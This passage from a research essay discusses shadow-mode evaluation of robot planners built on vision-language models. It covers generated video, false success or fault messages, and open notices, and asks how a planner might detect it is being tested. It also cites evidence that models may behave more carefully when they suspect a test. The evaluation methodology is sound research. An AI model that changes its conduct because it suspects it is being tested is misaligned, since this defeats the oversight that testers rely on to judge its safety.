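Errors also grow over time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed generated runs for 40 seconds and found that models with convincing short clips could later change the camera angle or mix up objects. Clearing a counter takes minutes, but Google DeepMind's runs lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them a new object still appeared. A planner that saw a second mug appear beside the first might conclude that it was in a simulation, so this set-up can make the planner suspect a test, which it was supposed to prevent.

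The video must also respond to actions as well as look good. Ma and colleagues found that a completely still video scores well on some standard measures of visual consistency, although it ignores every action. To a planner, that would look exactly like a robot that never moves. Speed is another problem, because a planner can't wait long for each frame. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that when the number of steps used to generate each prediction was cut to two, some world models ranked two policies in the opposite order from their order on the real robot.

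Physics simulators follow explicit rules for contact and gravity, so a mug the robot misses should stay on the counter, but they do not always predict real results better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the rankings of five policies in three simulators with their rankings on real robots. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. Training the policies briefly in the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation to 0.875. With so few policies, a single swap in the ranking changes these numbers noticeably.

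*Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds a virtual copy of a table from a depth-camera image, runs orders such as "PICK UP" in the copy using a physics simulator, and shows the resulting images to the planner, a vision-language model. If a simulated order fails or knocks something out of reach, the model revises the plan before the real arm moves. The software was built to improve plans, but it could also return simulated images to a planner in a shadow test. A kitchen would take more preparation than a table, because the software needs a second image of anything that opens, such as a dishwasher, showing it in another state.

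Combining this with the previous set-up would keep the generated part short. The planner would receive real frames for as long as its orders matched what the teleoperator did. At the first difference, the software would copy the scene, generate the result of the planner's next one or two orders, and end the run. This is a proposal, and the change from real to generated images might be easy to spot, but the test would use the world model only where the log contains no real evidence.

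The planner sees generated images of events that never happened in the kitchen. Testers can avoid deceiving it by stating in the prompt that the images after each order are predictions, but it may then behave as it does in a simulator.

### Reporting a success or a fault that did not happen

Testers could change the messages but not the images. When the planner sends "pick up the mug", the logging program could return "success" or a fault such as "arm paused, battery low".

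A false report of success can keep the planner from noticing if it receives no new images, as in Google's example program. With a live camera, the next frame shows the mug still on the counter. If the planner relies on the message, it orders the robot to put the mug in the sink, and the log then records a plan for a mug the robot never picked up. If it relies on the image instead, it has detected that the messages are unreliable. SayDo's software also reported successes that the arm had not achieved alone, but the software first moved the object into place, so the scene matched the message.

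A message reporting a plausible fault, such as a low battery, fits a motionless arm much better and gives the planner a reason not to suspect a test. But the sensible response to a low battery is to report it and wait, as the small model on the Spot robot did in the experiment by Hübel and colleagues. The log would then show how the planner handles a fault instead of how it clears a counter. The message also makes no sense if a teleoperator is moving the arm.

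False messages could do harm beyond the test. A robot can recover safely only if its planner and the people nearby rely on reports that the arm has stopped or that the gripper is still holding a knife. An operator who has seen false fault reports may dismiss a real one as part of a test. Planners later trained on the test logs could also learn to disregard real reports.

Testers can limit this harm by marking every altered message in the log, keeping such messages off operators' screens and out of training data, and starting each session with a fresh context. A model whose weights don't change can't carry what it learned into the next session unless its software saves notes. These precautions address the lasting effects if everyone follows them, but they don't help during the run, when a planner that has started treating its messages as unreliable may already be behaving differently. Messages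 about emergency stops and people near the robot should stay true in any test.

### Telling the planner that it is advising

A tester could also tell the planner about the arrangement. The prompt might read: "A person is steering this robot. After each step, name the step you would take next. The robot will not carry out your answers." If the planner then answers "pick up the mug" and the arm wipes the counter, the prompt has already explained the mismatch. The planner may still suspect that someone is evaluating its advice, but not because the robot did something else.

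Testers might want to hide a shadow test from the planner because what it advises may not predict what it commands. In SayDo, models were far less likely to choose the toy box for the knife when they gave a single answer or a complete plan than when they issued commands one at a time. A planner that knows it is only advising might be similarly careful, leading the tester to overestimate its safety. Ahlqvist and colleagues similarly argue that realism becomes important in tests of coding assistants if developers worry that models might behave better in a test than in service, although current models rarely appear to do so.

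However, SayDo doesn't show that openness causes the difference, because its two conditions also differed in whether the model worked step by step and saw the results. Nobody appears to have compared a planner that commands with one that advises while both receive the same frames at the same moments, so how much a test loses by being open is unknown. It would lose little if the planner's eventual job were to advise a human operator.

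Telling the planner that it is only advising makes the log easier to interpret. If the test is concealed, a trace that doesn't mention it doesn't prove that the planner noticed nothing. This problem doesn't arise when the planner already knows its role. Telling the planner also avoids giving it a reason to distrust its prompt and messages, and lets it comment freely on what the teleoperator is doing, which may be useful.

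A compromise is to put the same notice in the prompt of every session, live or shadow. It would tell the planner that in a small share of sessions the software logs orders without carrying them out, that it will not learn which sessions these are, and that it should treat every order as real. People in a drug trial similarly agree to take part without knowing whether they will receive the drug or a placebo. The notice is true in both kinds of session, and it also covers the false impression created by ending a run at the first difference.

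A planner that has read this notice may suspect a shadow test at any time, but the notice doesn't help it tell a shadow session from a live one, because it appears in both. If 1% of sessions are shadow runs and the inputs otherwise match, the planner has no reason to put the chance of a test above 1%, and treating a session as a test would be a mistake 99 times in 100. Even without the notice, a planner may suspect a test, because it may know from its training data that engineers run them.

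The more serious risk is that a planner running the live robot could think "this may only be a test" and become careless with a real knife. The instruction to treat every order as real is meant to prevent that, but a sentence in a prompt is weak protection. Testers should first compare supervised live sessions with and without the notice, and drop the notice if the planner is less careful with it.

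### Letting the robot carry out the orders

The last option is to let the robot carry out the plan while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it. When the planner sends the command "pick up the mug", the arm tries, and the next frame shows the result. If the grasp fails, "the step failed" is the correct conclusion. If the supervisor presses the stop button, the software can report that truthfully, as it would in service.

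A teleoperator could also act as the low-level policy and carry out each order unless it was dangerous. Hansen and Xu have already run ER 2 with a person steering the robot according to the planner's instructions. If the person declined an order, the software would report this to the planner, so it would not have to infer why nothing happened. The person may be more skilful than the robot's policy, so this version is a better test of the planner's choices than of the complete system.

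Shadow mode exists because some orders are too dangerous to carry out, even under supervision. Props make it possible to test some of these orders on a real robot. Google DeepMind's team first looked for hazards in generated video, then recreated some of them with a real robot and harmless stand-ins. In the videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. It made the same mistakes with the props. The researchers caution that such tests can't fully represent real conditions. A planner might also recognise a rubber knife and suspect a test.

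Real execution also takes time, which limits how many scenes a team can cover. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 robot trials, about 2.4 minutes each, and long household tasks would take longer. Simulators don't remove the need for real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on the robot.

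For harmless tasks such as moving a mug, supervised execution gives better evidence than any form of shadow mode, because only supervised execution shows the long-run effects of the planner's own decisions. Shadow mode is most useful for testing many more scenes than a team could supervise, and for testing orders that nobody should carry out even once.

### Measuring whether a set-up works

Testers can check a set-up by comparing it with supervised live runs of the same planner. The experiment proposed below borrows two measures from Williams and colleagues and from Ahlqvist and colleagues.

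The team would run each of a series of kitchen scenes twice, once live and once in shadow mode, with the mug on the same mark and the same people in the room. A coin toss would decide which run came first. The model version, prompt and settings would stay the same, and the software would save everything the planner received (images, messages and history) and when each item arrived. Scenes with real hazards would have to use props in both runs.

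A separate model would then compare the saved inputs from the two runs of a scene and choose which came from the shadow run, without seeing the planner's reasoning or its latest answer. If it could not detect a difference, it would be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 percentage points, so a set-up with a small but real difference could pass by chance. Using 400 pairs would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

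A score near 50% means little if the judge is poor at the task, so the team should also give it pairs from an ordinary shadow run, in which the planner's orders to a motionless robot stay in the history. A competent judge should identify nearly all of those. One judge should be a copy of the planner, since a different model might miss clues the planner can use. The records should also be the same length. Ahlqvist and colleagues suspected that some of their simulated sessions were easy to spot because they contained three to five times as many words as the others.

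The second measure is the number of reasoning traces containing doubts about whether the plan is being carried out. A reader would sort these remarks into groups: a step failed, the robot is not responding to orders, someone else is in control, or this is a test. The live runs need the same count, because traces from working robots also contain remarks about unresponsive arms. Only a higher rate in the shadow runs would suggest that the set-up had revealed the test. If none of 100 shadow runs contained such a remark, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

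A language model could do most of this reading, but people should check a sample. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, and a judge that answered one question per call matched the labels better than one that scored everything at once. They treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. A model's ability to pick out the test when asked is closer to an upper bound. The rate at which a planner notices the test probably lies between the two.

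The judge can't assess the openly advising set-up, because the prompt identifies the shadow run. The team would have to compare the planner's orders directly for that set-up, and the same comparison is worth making for all the others. It would check whether the planner chooses the mug, repeats itself and asks for help equally often at matching points in the shadow and live runs. Some differences will occur by chance, so the team should also run some scenes live twice to see how much the planner varies between live runs.

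If the planner's orders differ by more than that while the judge scores 50%, the shadow and live inputs probably differ in some way the judge missed, since a planner can respond only to what it receives. The team could then replace parts of the shadow input, such as the wording of the messages or the delay before each frame, with their live counterparts one at a time until the difference in orders disappears.
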